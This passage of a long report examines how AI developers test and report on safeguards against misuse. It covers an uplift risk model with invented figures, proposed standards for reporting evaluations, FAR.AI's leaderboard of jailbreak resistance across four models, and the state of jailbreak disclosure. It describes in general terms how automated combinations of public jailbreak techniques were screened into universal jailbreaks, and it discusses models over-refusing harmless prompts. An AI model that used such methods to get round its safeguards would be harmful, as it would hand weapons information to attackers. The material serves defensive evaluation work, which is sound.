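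Most of these rules make the red team's job easier than an attacker's. A real novice would have no grader and couldn't start with the easiest questions. The developer also hires people with a record of breaking safeguards, pays them bonuses for success and replaces those who fall far behind. They may not hold shares in the company, because a shareholder would have a reason to fail. If these experts need 40 days, a novice should need at least as long.

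The test produces a curve for each red-teamer, showing how many requests they had got the model to fulfil after a given time spent evading the safeguards. The developer adds time for account bans, combines the curves and extends them beyond the end of the test. Clymer and colleagues consider this extrapolation difficult and prefer testing that continues for as long as the model is available.

The combined curve goes into the uplift model. For any situation $A$, the expected damage per year is

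$$R_A = a\,D \int_0^\infty p_A(t)\, f_T(t)\, dt,$$

where $a$ is the number of attempts a year, $D$ is the damage from a successful one, $p_A(t)$ is the chance of success after an attacker has invested time $t$, and $f_T(t)$ describes how long attackers keep going before they stop. The developer calculates this for a world with the safeguarded model and for a world without the model, and subtracts:

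$$U = R_{\text{post}} - R_{\text{none}}.$$

Here uplift means the extra damage across all attackers, not one person's improved chances. The safeguards enter the calculation only through $p_{\text{post}}$, the success curve for an unguarded model after it is delayed by the time spent on evasion. The paper's formula for $R_{\text{none}}$ also uses the unguarded curve, which looks like a slip because the paper's definitions require the curve without AI. If $U$ is below a threshold the developer set in advance, the developer may release the model.

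### A calculation with invented inputs

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that an attacker needs 200 answers and can use 10 a day, so an unguarded model would take 20 days to provide them. The red team finds that evasion adds 40 days. The other inputs are also invented:

- Ten people a year make an attempt, which by definition lasts at least two weeks.
- A success causes $1 billion of damage.
- Anyone who gets all 200 answers has a 1% chance of success, and anyone who stops earlier has none.
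- Without AI, reaching the same 1% chance takes 180 days.
- After the first two weeks, half of the remaining attackers give up every 15 days.
- The developer will accept up to $20 million of added damage a year.

If all ten attackers kept going for long enough, the expected damage would be $10 \times 0.01 \times \$1\text{ billion} = \$100$ million a year. With safeguards, they have to last 60 days. Only about 12% of them do ($2^{-(60-14)/15}$), so the expected damage is about $12 million. Hardly anyone would last the 180 days needed without AI, so nearly all of this is uplift. The uplift is below the threshold, so the developer releases the model. Without safeguards, 76% of attackers would last the 20 days needed, and the uplift would be $76 million.

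The red team measured the 40 days, but the attackers' patience is a guess. Changing only that guess gives these results:

| Time for half the remaining attackers to give up | Added damage a year, no safeguards | Added damage a year, with safeguards | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 days | $76 million | $12 million | Release |
| 30 days | $85 million | $32 million | Do not release |
| 365 days | $26 million | $19 million | Release |

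Doubling the attackers' patience from 15 to 30 days nearly triples the estimate and reverses the decision, although the safeguards and the red team's results are the same. The attackers in the last row almost never give up, so they cause more damage in total, but most of them would have lasted the 180 days without AI, so the model adds less damage.

Developers can also run the calculation backwards to find how long evasion must take, which answers the question about the two weeks. With the original inputs, the safeguards meet the $20 million threshold if evasion takes at least 29 days, a target that a red team can test. If half the attackers give up every 30 days instead, the minimum rises to 59 days.

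### After release

A safeguard that takes 40 days to evade may take only an afternoon a month later if somebody has published a universal jailbreak. The hypothetical developer therefore keeps its red team working after release, and lets it search the internet and buy jailbreaks as a novice might. When the estimate approaches the threshold, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

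To check whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a release in which the safeguards suddenly stop working. Once a universal jailbreak appeared, risk rose quickly and later levelled off at a higher value. With the paper's example inputs, risk took three months to cross the threshold, so a month was short enough. In the invented example above, a month would be too long, because an attacker who started on the day the jailbreak appeared would have all 200 answers after 20 days. Clymer and colleagues say their month is arbitrary, and they leave harms that develop within days as an open problem.

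An estimate based on the red team's hours can also become outdated when attackers get better tools. In February 2026, AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If novices could get a similar tool, an estimate based on manual work would need replacing.

### The objection that the inputs are guesses

The formula depends on how many people will attempt an attack each year, how long they will persist and how much damage a successful attack will do. No statistics on any of these exist for attacks with AI-assisted weapons, which is why Anthropic argued in the same month that no quantitative target was yet feasible. A developer that wanted to release a model could also choose guesses that would justify releasing it.

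Clymer and colleagues concede most of this. They write that some of the model's assumptions are false, presumably including the assumption that AI affects risk only by saving attackers time. They reply that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none, and that a developer can choose cautious values. They also warn against too much caution, because a model that keeps raising false alarms would burden companies for no reason.

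The appeal to caution is the weaker part of this reply. It isn't always obvious which value is the cautious one, since assuming extremely patient attackers lowered the estimate in the table. The safety case's only evidence that the uplift model is cautious is "Expert assessment", and the experts would be judging their own guesses or those of colleagues.

The other half is more persuasive. A company that decides without a formula still relies on beliefs about attackers, but readers can't see them. Anthropic published no such calculation in 2025, so a critic who thinks attackers are twice as patient can't change that number and see whether the conclusion changes. Some guesses also matter less when a developer compares two sets of safeguards, because the number of attempts and the damage per success multiply both results and cancel out of the ratio. In the example, safeguards remove 84% of the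 added damage whatever those two numbers are. That figure still depends on how patient attackers are, and it falls to 62% if half of them give up every 30 days.

This makes the model more useful for comparing safeguards and finding which guess matters most than for showing that risk is below a particular dollar figure. It also fits harms like malware less well, because there are many routes to the same kind of harm and no set of requests will represent them all. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing tasks that are unusually easy or close to legitimate work, reasoning that someone who can't get help with those probably can't get help with the rest.

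The Institute doesn't present this as the only way to justify a release. A developer could still argue that its model isn't capable enough to be dangerous, or it could help society withstand attacks, for instance by finding and fixing flaws in critical infrastructure first. In the uplift model, helping society withstand attacks would lower the chance that an attack succeeds or the damage if it does.

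### Whether anyone has used them

No developer appears to have published a completed template, or a misuse safety case that connects red-team results to a risk threshold. Several have partly adopted the idea. In April 2025, Google DeepMind said in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* that it aimed to construct safety cases showing that the risk of misuse was "tolerably low". Four months later, it released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think based on a safety case it did not publish.

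Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 is closer in form. It defends its assessment of one risk through eight numbered claims, several with sub-claims, much as Clymer and colleagues recommend. One of the eight is that Anthropic's threat modelling is sufficient. But the risk assessed is that models pursue goals their developers did not intend, rather than that people misuse them.

OpenAI turned to safety cases after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The post calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. By November, OpenAI's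 *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced. Both posts are mainly about controlling the models themselves.

The Institute said in February 2025 that it expected to update its principles as the field advanced. There is no new version of the principles or of the example safety case on AISI's blog or in its list of red-team research, which runs to late November 2026, though the Institute could have revised the files without a post. In October, it published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), following a commitment by the prime minister to work towards principles and standards for the most capable systems. Unlike the principles, this newer work starts from risks that now emerge while companies are still developing a model, before any customer can misuse it. The Institute hopes to agree with developers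 on best practice that could later inform formal technical standards, and says it is not seeking to impose requirements on them.

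## Proposed standards for reporting evaluations

The AI Security Institute's principles take a developer through an argument for its safeguards, but they don't list what a report on each test should include. Three other proposals do, at least in part. STREAM, from August 2025, covers tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from June 2026, makes seven recommendations about safeguards. In November 2026, Anthropic published advice on building safety evaluations of any kind. Only GovAI's proposal is about safeguards against misuse, so a developer would have to adapt the other two.

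### STREAM's 28 criteria

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes that system cards contain enough detail for outsiders to judge the tests. For example, a company may report that its model beats the human average without describing the people it was compared with. Or it may change a published test, as OpenAI did for o3 when it turned a multiple-choice benchmark about laboratory protocols into open-ended questions. The change made the test harder and more realistic, but readers need to know about it to interpret the score.

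The standard has 28 criteria in six categories. The last column of the table shows how each category would apply to a test of safeguards.

| Category | What the report must contain | Use in a safeguard evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance (3 criteria) | The capability and threat model; which scores would show that the capability is present or absent; a sample question and answer | Carries over |
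| Construction and grading (9) | Number and format of questions; origin of the answer key; who or what graded the answers, how, and with how much agreement | Carries over for fixed sets of prompts; red-teaming also needs the testers' skills and hours |
| Elicitation (3) | Model version; active safeguards and attempts to bypass them; methods of bringing out the model's full ability | Carries over, with the attacks in place of the last item |
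| Model performance (3) | Average or best score; uncertainty and number of runs; results under other conditions | Carries over in part |
| Baseline (5) | Human testers' qualifications, scores and working conditions, or a reason for having none and another comparison | Needs a different comparison, such as the same model without safeguards |
| Interpretation (5) | The conclusion and its evidence; what would have changed it; a forecast; time for review before release; disagreements | Carries over |

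Usually between 19 and 23 of the 28 criteria apply to any one test, because some are alternatives. For example, developers don't need to give details about graders for a multiple-choice test, or explain the lack of a human baseline if the test has one.

Each criterion has a minimum and a longer list of requirements for full credit. A report gets half a point if it meets the minimum, a full point if it also meets most of the other requirements, and zero if it doesn't meet the minimum. On uncertainty, for example, a report earns half a point for giving a confidence interval and a full point if it also gives the number of runs. Only details in the system card itself count, not those in somebody else's paper. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every criterion.

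A developer may withhold hazardous details without losing points if its report confirms that it gave them to an independent party, such as a government institute, and includes a statement from that party. The transparency index has no such option, so Anthropic scored zero for keeping its tests private.

Like the index, STREAM measures only the quality of reporting. A developer could run a badly designed test and still get full marks if it described the test well enough for readers to see the flaws.

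### From capabilities to safeguards

Testers often measure capabilities on a version of the model without safeguards. A safeguard test measures the model's refusals, so the tested version should have the same protections as the one customers use. STREAM's criterion on active safeguards is useful for both kinds of test. For full credit, a developer must describe how hard it tried to get past the safeguards, for example in hours. Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think left out this figure.

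The criteria on interpretation would also improve safeguard reports. A developer must state what evidence would have changed its conclusion and whether it registered that standard before the test. In 2025, Anthropic did not name a result that would have counted as failure. A similar rule for safeguards would have required it to commit to something like "a universal jailbreak in under 40 hours means we don't release". Developers must also report how long their staff had to consider the results, because some teams have had only hours or days before a release.

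McCaslin and colleagues' threat-model criterion requires less detail than their example, which describes novices with at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000. The criterion requires only the type of attacker, the kind of weapon and the model capabilities that would help. A developer can therefore earn the point without specifying money, time or access, or saying which attackers it has left out.

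Averages and confidence intervals apply only partly to safeguard tests. They describe how a score might vary if the developer repeated the same kind of test, whereas an attacker looks for an approach the test missed. McCaslin and colleagues note a similar problem with capabilities, where a model's best score may matter more than its average. They also warn that meeting STREAM's criteria is not sufficient for reports on red-teaming or uplift studies. Because STREAM is about capabilities, its criteria don't cover false-positive rates, account bans or monitoring after release.

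### GovAI's seven recommendations

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, US officials worried that people might get around its safeguards. According to SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, the officials improvised and passed on their concerns informally. GovAI's report starts from the premise that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them between models. The report has had extensive feedback but no formal peer review.

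The first recommendation is that developers report results on shared benchmarks, with a separate figure for each category of biological risk and a false-positive rate on harmless prompts. Today each company writes its own prompts, so a 99% score at one company may be easier to achieve than a 90% score at another. Separate figures would show when a model refuses questions about toxins but answers questions about viruses.

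The second is a standard way to report robustness. It should cover both how easily people can bypass the safeguards and how well the model performs once they have. Anthropic's 2025 uplift trial addressed the latter. Two models could take equally long to jailbreak, but one might then give excellent answers while the other gives confused ones.

Third, GovAI proposes a separate judgement of adequacy for each major deployment configuration. A single figure for GPT-6 Astra would be misleading because its access tiers let users do very different things.

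GovAI's fourth recommendation is that developers specify how safeguard requirements rise with uplift inside a capability tier, before a model reaches the next one. OpenAI put ChatGPT agent in its "High" tier for biology in 2025, and *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) reports that it later put GPT-5.5 there too. If GPT-5.5 helps an attacker more, safeguards that were adequate for ChatGPT agent may not be adequate for it.

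Fifth, developers should report how they reassess and update their safeguards after new findings. OpenAI's GPT-5 card shows why this is useful, since it describes a jailbreak that was still "being patched".

The last two recommendations protect legitimate research. As models become more useful to scientists, GovAI wants developers to offer vetted researchers trusted access, and to add oversight wherever they relax a model's restrictions. Anthropic added this oversight for its exempted customers but not for its contractors.

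GovAI acknowledges that these steps don't fully assess safeguards. Current tests mostly examine the model and neglect access controls and monitoring after release. GovAI offers only a preliminary framework of questions about these. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) addresses a small part of the problem, which is how to separate the effect of a provider's own safeguards from that of filters added downstream.

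GovAI also sketches "safeguard levels", which would combine results from all parts of the defence to indicate whether a given deployment is adequately protected against a given type of attacker. A regulator could use a level more easily than a dozen separate results, but a combined score could hide a weak component. If an attacker can get trusted access with a forged letter from a university, excellent classifiers on the public version won't help. A level should therefore probably depend on the easiest way in, not on an average.

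### A 98% refusal rate on a shared benchmark

Meta claimed that its Muse Spark model refused 98% of requests about bioweapons, according to *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026). A shared benchmark could make such a figure much more informative. SecureBio built one in BioTIER, where 15 experts with doctorates wrote 542 prompts:

- 249 on the most dangerous topics, such as getting hold of live pathogens, which a model should refuse for general users
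- 149 on research with both legitimate and harmful uses, which it should refuse for the public but may answer for verified researchers
- 144 on harmless biology, including questions that sound risky, which it should always answer

Suppose a company reports that its model, A, refuses 98% of harmful biology requests. A competitor's model, B, refuses 94%, so A looks safer. The table gives invented results for both models on a benchmark with rounded versions of SecureBio's three sets.

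| Prompts refused | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Most dangerous (250) | 242 | 250 |
| Legitimate and harmful uses (150) | 150 | 126 |
| **All harmful (400)** | **392 (98%)** | **376 (94%)** |
| Harmless (150) | 60 (40%) | 6 (4%) |

Compared with B, A wrongly refuses ten times as many harmless prompts, and it still answers eight of the most dangerous ones. It may be reacting to alarming words, in which case it would block a student's question about anthrax vaccines but miss a dangerous request phrased in polite academic language. Marshall and colleagues varied the tone and framing of their prompts to detect this. Most readers would now prefer B, although its headline figure is lower.

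The difference would matter even more in use. If one biology question in 10,000 is harmful, a million questions include 100 harmful ones. At the rates in the table, A would stop 98 of them and B would stop 94, but A would also block about 400,000 harmless questions and B about 40,000. Both counts of blocked harmless questions are probably too high, since ordinary questions are easier to classify than benchmark questions.

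B's result also depends on who its users are. If a company offered B unchanged to verified virologists, the 126 refusals in the second row would count as mistakes, and the false-positive rate would rise from 4% to 44% even though the model's answers would be identical. GovAI's first and third recommendations therefore work best together.

None of this shows how well either model would withstand a jailbreak, because BioTIER tests how models respond to direct requests. A developer would still need the robustness measures in GovAI's second recommendation.

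### Anthropic's advice on safety evaluations

Anthropic's post of 13 November 2026 covers subjects from self-harm to cyberattacks. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes its warning that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". Anthropic also objects to judging safety by refusal rates alone, because a model that refuses every question about suicide would score well but fail a person who needs support.

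The main proposal described in Business Standard is to test whole conversations. One AI model plays the user and responds to what the tested model says, so each conversation can develop differently. In one example, the user presents a romance scam as an attempt to find a partner for a recently widowed relative. Each question looks harmless, but together they show an intention to target vulnerable people. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate response at any point.

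Failing a whole conversation for one bad response is a much stricter rule than grading each response separately. If a model responded well 99% of the time and its mistakes were independent, it would fail almost a tenth of conversations with ten responses and about a quarter of those with 30. A report therefore has to state how long the conversations were.

Independent evidence supports this approach. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that 15 models ranked differently in single-message tests than in tests with whole conversations, and that switching on one model's reasoning mode roughly halved its failures.

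That last result also supports Anthropic's request that developers document the configuration they tested. In a document about its research grants, Anthropic gives more specific advice not to test through the API if the claim is about a consumer chatbot. GovAI goes further and wants results for every major configuration, not only a description of the one the developer chose.

Anthropic also wants developers to report statistical uncertainty. In the invented example, Model B answered none of the 250 most dangerous prompts. A model that answers 1.2% of such prompts would still have a 5% chance of answering none of the 250, so reporting only "0%" would overstate the certainty of the result.

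Because people can't read thousands of conversations, developers often use a model to grade them. Anthropic warns that such graders may prefer longer answers, or rate an answer as safe because it includes a warning, even if harmful details follow. It asks developers to check graders against human experts. A grader can fail such a check. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* tested its automatic scoring on responses it had held back, found the scoring inadequate, and drew no conclusion about how much harmful content the safeguards removed.

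As Business Standard and Ryan describe it, Anthropic's advice doesn't include stating how much skill, money or time the attacker has. A simulated user who gradually changes the subject is more realistic than a fixed list of questions, but less persistent than the four people who beat Anthropic's classifiers in the 2025 public challenge, each after dozens of hours of work.

### Adoption and objections

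No developer appears to have adopted any of the three proposals in full. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM. Each report contained useful details that the others lacked. All three came out in the spring of 2025, before STREAM, so the comparison can't show whether STREAM changed how developers report their evaluations.

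OpenAI's Astra card comes close to GovAI's first recommendation because it includes SecureBio's refusal rates for both harmful and harmless requests. It falls short of the third because it doesn't specify whether the public uses the version that SecureBio tested. Anthropic's advice is newer than any of the system cards discussed so far. In related work, NTI and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, have set up an international group on evaluating biological capabilities.

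Developers don't seem to have published objections to the three proposals either. The nearest thing is *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), a brief from their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. It makes no claims about the best combination of safeguards, on the grounds that measuring their resistance to new attacks is still "an active research area". That is a reason not to set a pass mark yet, such as FAR.AI's minimum standard for a set of known jailbreaks in *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), but it is a poor reason to withhold the number of hours that red-teamers worked.

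McCaslin and colleagues expected complaints about workload and secrecy. They asked companies for feedback, removed or changed criteria that experts considered sensitive, and wrote a three-page template for developers to fill in. Workload would be a more serious problem under GovAI's third recommendation, because OpenAI would need at least five sets of results for Astra alone.

Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* finds that companies often reveal little about their biological tests. Fear of helping attackers is a legitimate reason for secrecy, but Epoch AI doubts that it is the full explanation.

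Anthropic's other reason for keeping tests private is that published questions can end up in training data, which is a real problem for shared benchmarks. SecureBio wants developers to use BioTIER before they release a model, but a developer that trained on the 542 prompts could get an excellent score without making its safeguards any better at recognising other dangerous requests. An outside group could reduce this problem by keeping some of the prompts secret and running that part of the test itself.

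## FAR.AI's independent test of four models

An outside group can also test safeguards without the developer's help by attacking the product that customers use. FAR.AI, the research non-profit that had spent 40 hours testing ChatGPT agent, used this approach in the summer of 2026 to test Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5. The maker of Grok is now called SpaceXAI.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the announcement of 29 July, explains why FAR.AI ran the same attacks on all four models. Developers usually compare a model's safeguards with those of the model before it, which can show improvement but doesn't show how the safeguards compare with a competitor's.

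### The requests and the attacks

FAR.AI compiled 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half state a harmful purpose openly. The other half are technical requests with little or no legitimate use, so an attacker can't make them look innocent by leaving out the purpose. Two outside experts rated each technical request. They disagreed most about chemistry and explosives, where more of the information also has industrial or educational uses.

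FAR.AI took more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques and wrote software to combine them. The software assembled 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500. Trying every attack with every request on four models would have taken over two million attempts, so FAR.AI screened the attacks first. To pass the screening, an attack had to succeed on at least half of eight requests in a domain, and then on at least half of 24 others. FAR.AI counted the attack as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain if it then succeeded on at least three quarters of all 72 requests in the domain.

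A language model graded the answers on whether they complied, whether they were relevant and how many harmful details from a checklist they contained. FAR.AI's red-teamers labelled 600 answers to check the grader. The grader had wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed attempts as successes and missed 23.6% of the successes, so FAR.AI probably undercounted the successful jailbreaks.

### Results

FAR.AI also sent the 360 requests without any jailbreak, ten times each. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro each gave a harmful answer at least once to one of the requests, a refusal rate of 99.7%. When FAR.AI tried to jailbreak the models, it found 249 universal jailbreaks for Gemini and none for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two models would have seemed equally safe to a reader who saw only the refusal rates.

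Claude Fable 5 answered none of the plain requests, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for it. Grok 4.5 answered 15 of the plain requests and had 448 universal jailbreaks. The random attacks account for 63 of Grok's jailbreaks and 18 of Gemini's. There were half as many red-teamer attacks, but they account for the other 385 of Grok's jailbreaks and 231 of Gemini's. Many of the attacks share most of their parts, so these jailbreaks do not represent hundreds of separate weaknesses.

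FAR.AI put the cost of finding a universal jailbreak at about $58 for Grok, $278 for Gemini and over $14,200 for the other two. It described this as a gap of more than a hundredfold. The August version of *AI Security Leaderboard*, the technical paper, repeats the main claims, but a table in its appendix gives different costs:

| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
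|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 | over $14,200 |
| Biological | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 | over $14,200 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 | over $14,200 |
| Cyberattacks | $206 | $581 | over $14,200 |

The biology row is the most surprising. "Over $14,200" means that FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models in the domain that worried developers most in 2025. The headline results don't show this. According to the announcement, $58 was enough for an attack that got harmful information from Grok in every domain. Both results could be true if that attack fell short of the cut-off in biology.

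Filters probably explain much of this. When FAR.AI sent plain biology requests, Google's API blocked 97 to 100% of them before the model wrote anything, and SpaceXAI's blocked 81 to 83%. Neither API blocked any of the plain requests about cyberattacks, so any refusals had to come from the model. Google did not say in its 2025 card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think whether it used classifiers to block dangerous answers. By sending requests to a later Gemini model, FAR.AI found that Google's API was blocking some of them.

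The costs in the table come from a formula:

$$\text{cost} \approx \text{price per request} \times \text{attacks tried before one works} \times \text{requests per attack}.$$

The cost estimate assumes an attacker who saves money by trying each attack on eight requests and running only the promising ones on about 100. It also adjusts for attacks that are nearly the same. An attacker who skipped the eight-request test would pay a median of $925 for Grok instead of $164, and $3,300 for Gemini instead of $393. The ranking of the models is more reliable than the dollar figures because it stayed the same under every setting FAR.AI tried.

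The lower headline figures may come from a simpler measure in the paper, total spending divided by the number of jailbreaks found. If so, the "hundredfold" claim compares results from two different methods. With the medians from the table, the gap is still at least 87-fold for Grok and 36-fold for Gemini. The abstract also calls cybersecurity Grok's weakest domain, at $24, but in the table it is the most expensive to jailbreak of the four domains in which Grok failed.

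### The Minimal Standard for Safeguards

FAR.AI published its attacks as the basis of a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which specifies what a model should resist. It chose attacks that other developers already defend against. The standard therefore identifies models that lack protection available elsewhere, but a model that meets it may still be easy to break in other ways. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems, or use it to decide which models to test more thoroughly.

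The paper recommends several layers of defence, including separate filters on requests and answers and monitors that read the model's reasoning. FAR.AI attributes the strong results of Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol to more than a year of work on such layers. This explanation is plausible, but FAR.AI tested each system as a whole and could not switch off individual layers.

### What a zero means

Suppose that a share $p$ of all the attacks FAR.AI could have drawn would work on a model. The chance that 1,000 random draws all fail is $(1-p)^{1000}$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest $p$ that is still reasonably consistent with finding nothing:

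$$(1-p)^{1000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{1000} = 0.3\%.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit is about three divided by the number of draws. Here, with 95% confidence, fewer than about 0.3% of the random combinations are universal jailbreaks for Fable or GPT-5.6 Sol in a given domain.

A 0.3% limit can still leave many jailbreaks, because FAR.AI's techniques allow hundreds of millions of valid combinations. Even for 100 million, 0.3% is 300,000. The red-teamer's 500 attacks are also useful evidence, but they don't lower the limit, because a person chose them and the calculation requires random draws.

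By the same kind of reasoning, FAR.AI thinks an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200 to find a universal jailbreak, if one exists and the attacker searches in the same way. Nobody found a jailbreak at that price. The figure is the same for both models, so it doesn't show which is harder to break.

The calculation also assumes that the grader correctly identifies successful jailbreaks. In biology it missed a third of the successful answers. If it missed the same share for every attack, an attack that always worked would score about 67%, below the 75% cut-off. The share must have varied somewhat, because the same arithmetic gives 73% for explosives, where FAR.AI did find universal jailbreaks. Still, the missed answers make the zeros in biology less certain.

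FAR.AI argues that the grader's errors don't change the comparison between models. Its sample of labelled answers supports this for Gemini and Grok. The sample contained no successful jailbreaks of Anthropic's or OpenAI's models, so it can't show how often the grader would miss one.

These results don't cover attacks outside the set. FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies because they cost too much to run at this scale. Cisco found that even models that rarely failed on single messages failed more often when the attacker kept adapting. In early August, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) mentioned a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol that had produced help with cyberattacks. Gleave heads FAR.AI, and Barton-Cooper is a red-teamer at MATS, another research non-profit.

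### The six questions, applied to FAR.AI's test

FAR.AI describes its attacker more clearly than most developers do, but the attacker is unusual, someone who already has FAR.AI's software, works through a list of ready-made attacks and doesn't learn from failures. FAR.AI sets no limit on the attacker's time or skill, and warns that for anyone without its tools the dollar figures are useful only for comparison. The formula also leaves out account bans, for which Clymer and colleagues would add time. FAR.AI made about 60,000 attempts on each model in the first round of screening alone, and an ordinary customer who did the same might well lose the account.

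FAR.AI tested each model through its developer's API, using text conversations without tools. The results therefore don't cover chat apps, agents or trusted access. This matters particularly for Fable, because its API and apps treat flagged requests differently.

FAR.AI defines the outputs well by listing the topics in each domain and scoring answers against checklists. But the grader checked only that the details were present, without verifying them. In 2025, Anthropic argued that jailbreaks make a model's answers worse. FAR.AI cites newer research suggesting that this effect disappears as models become more capable, and plans to test capability more directly in later versions.

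All 360 requests were harmful, so the test gives no false-positive rate. That rate would be most useful for Fable, because Anthropic's API blocked every plain request in all five domains before the model wrote anything.

FAR.AI shared the full report with the companies before publication so that they could correct errors. It redacted details of the successful jailbreaks from the public version, but governments, AI safety institutes, developers and established security researchers can request them. FAR.AI also tests models for developers before release, including for OpenAI, whose model did well in this test. OpenAI may therefore have had more chances than some competitors to fix the weaknesses that FAR.AI's methods find, though this doesn't make the result wrong.

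Gray Swan (2026), a security company with a similar mix of private and public work, says it pays for its public tests itself, keeps editorial control and publishes a policy on conflicts of interest. It launched its own public tracker of AI risks in December.

### The companies' replies and later rankings

Rohin Shah, who directs work on AGI safety at Google DeepMind, replied that the results were not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety, because jailbreaks differ in severity. This is a fair objection, since FAR.AI did not measure how much the answers would help an attacker. However, each of the 249 attacks got detailed answers to most of the requests in a domain, and Shah did not explain why that should be acceptable. Anthropic said the findings reflected its investment in safeguards. OpenAI and SpaceXAI did not answer a reporter's request for comment.

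In August, the security company F5 (2026) also ranked Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last, which supports part of the result. But such rankings go out of date quickly. In a later edition of F5's ranking, *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, Grok 4.7 High is third, ahead of Claude Opus 5.

By December, all four companies had newer models, and Gray Swan included several of them in its tracker. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Gray Swan found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure. FAR.AI used fixed attacks, so it could not have tested for this.

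### Obstacles to outside testing and reporting

Unlike most researchers, FAR.AI has contacts at the companies it tests. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer any concrete way to report a jailbreak. Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google directs people to the feedback buttons in its products, which have no place to describe how a jailbreak works. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, using the address it gave for such reports. He included evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, but received only an automated reply.

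Other researchers have had similar experiences. Futurism reports that when Fire and Rokach warned several developers about a universal jailbreak, some didn't respond and others said it fell outside their bug bounty programs.

For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, OpenAI and Anthropic require researchers to apply to a bug bounty and sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed, unless it consents to disclosure. If the same jailbreak works on a competitor's model, the researcher may not be free to warn that competitor. The companies also judge the severity of each report themselves, often by private criteria, and they have a reason to play down successful attacks.

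Researchers who work outside these programmes also face a legal problem. Companies' usage policies forbid attempts to get harmful answers, so testing can break them. Many companies promise not to take action against people who look for ordinary security flaws in good faith, but they often exclude jailbreaks from those programmes, so it is unclear whether the promise applies to jailbreak research.

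Anthropic has shown that a more open arrangement is possible. After the US government cut off access to Fable 5 over an alleged cyber jailbreak, the company opened a channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of that model. Anyone can report a jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish once the timing is agreed. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports, and the channel doesn't cover biological or chemical weapons.

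### Proposed remedies

Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that some secrecy is necessary until the developer has fixed a jailbreak. They want confidentiality agreements to cover harmful answers and full prompts, but to let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. They also want researchers to be free to tell governments and other affected developers about jailbreaks. They ask companies to accept reports all year, share jailbreak data with one another and publish their criteria for rating severity, ideally with an appeal to an independent expert. These measures would not by themselves protect a researcher whose testing breaks a usage policy.

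For the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse. A researcher would report a jailbreak once, and the clearinghouse would rate it, notify all affected companies and give them a limited time to respond before publication. It would also publish how long each company took to fix its model. They cite CERT/CC as an example, an American centre that has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. FLARE-AI, a tool that university researchers released in July 2026, already sends reports about AI systems to CERT/CC, although developers can choose not to take part. A clearinghouse would have to guard its records, since a collection of working jailbreaks would be valuable to thieves.

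There has been more progress on a shared severity scale. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks and asked for comments by 21 December. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the draft scores each jailbreak from zero to three on four criteria: how much capability an attacker gains, how widely the jailbreak applies, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. Capability gain matters most, and the draft measures it against what attackers can already get elsewhere, including from other models.

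That is sensible for deciding which jailbreak to fix first. Given FAR.AI's results, however, a jailbreak that gets help with a cyberattack from one company's model could receive a low score if another company's less protected model gives the same help to anyone willing to spend $206.

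## What laws and official guidance require

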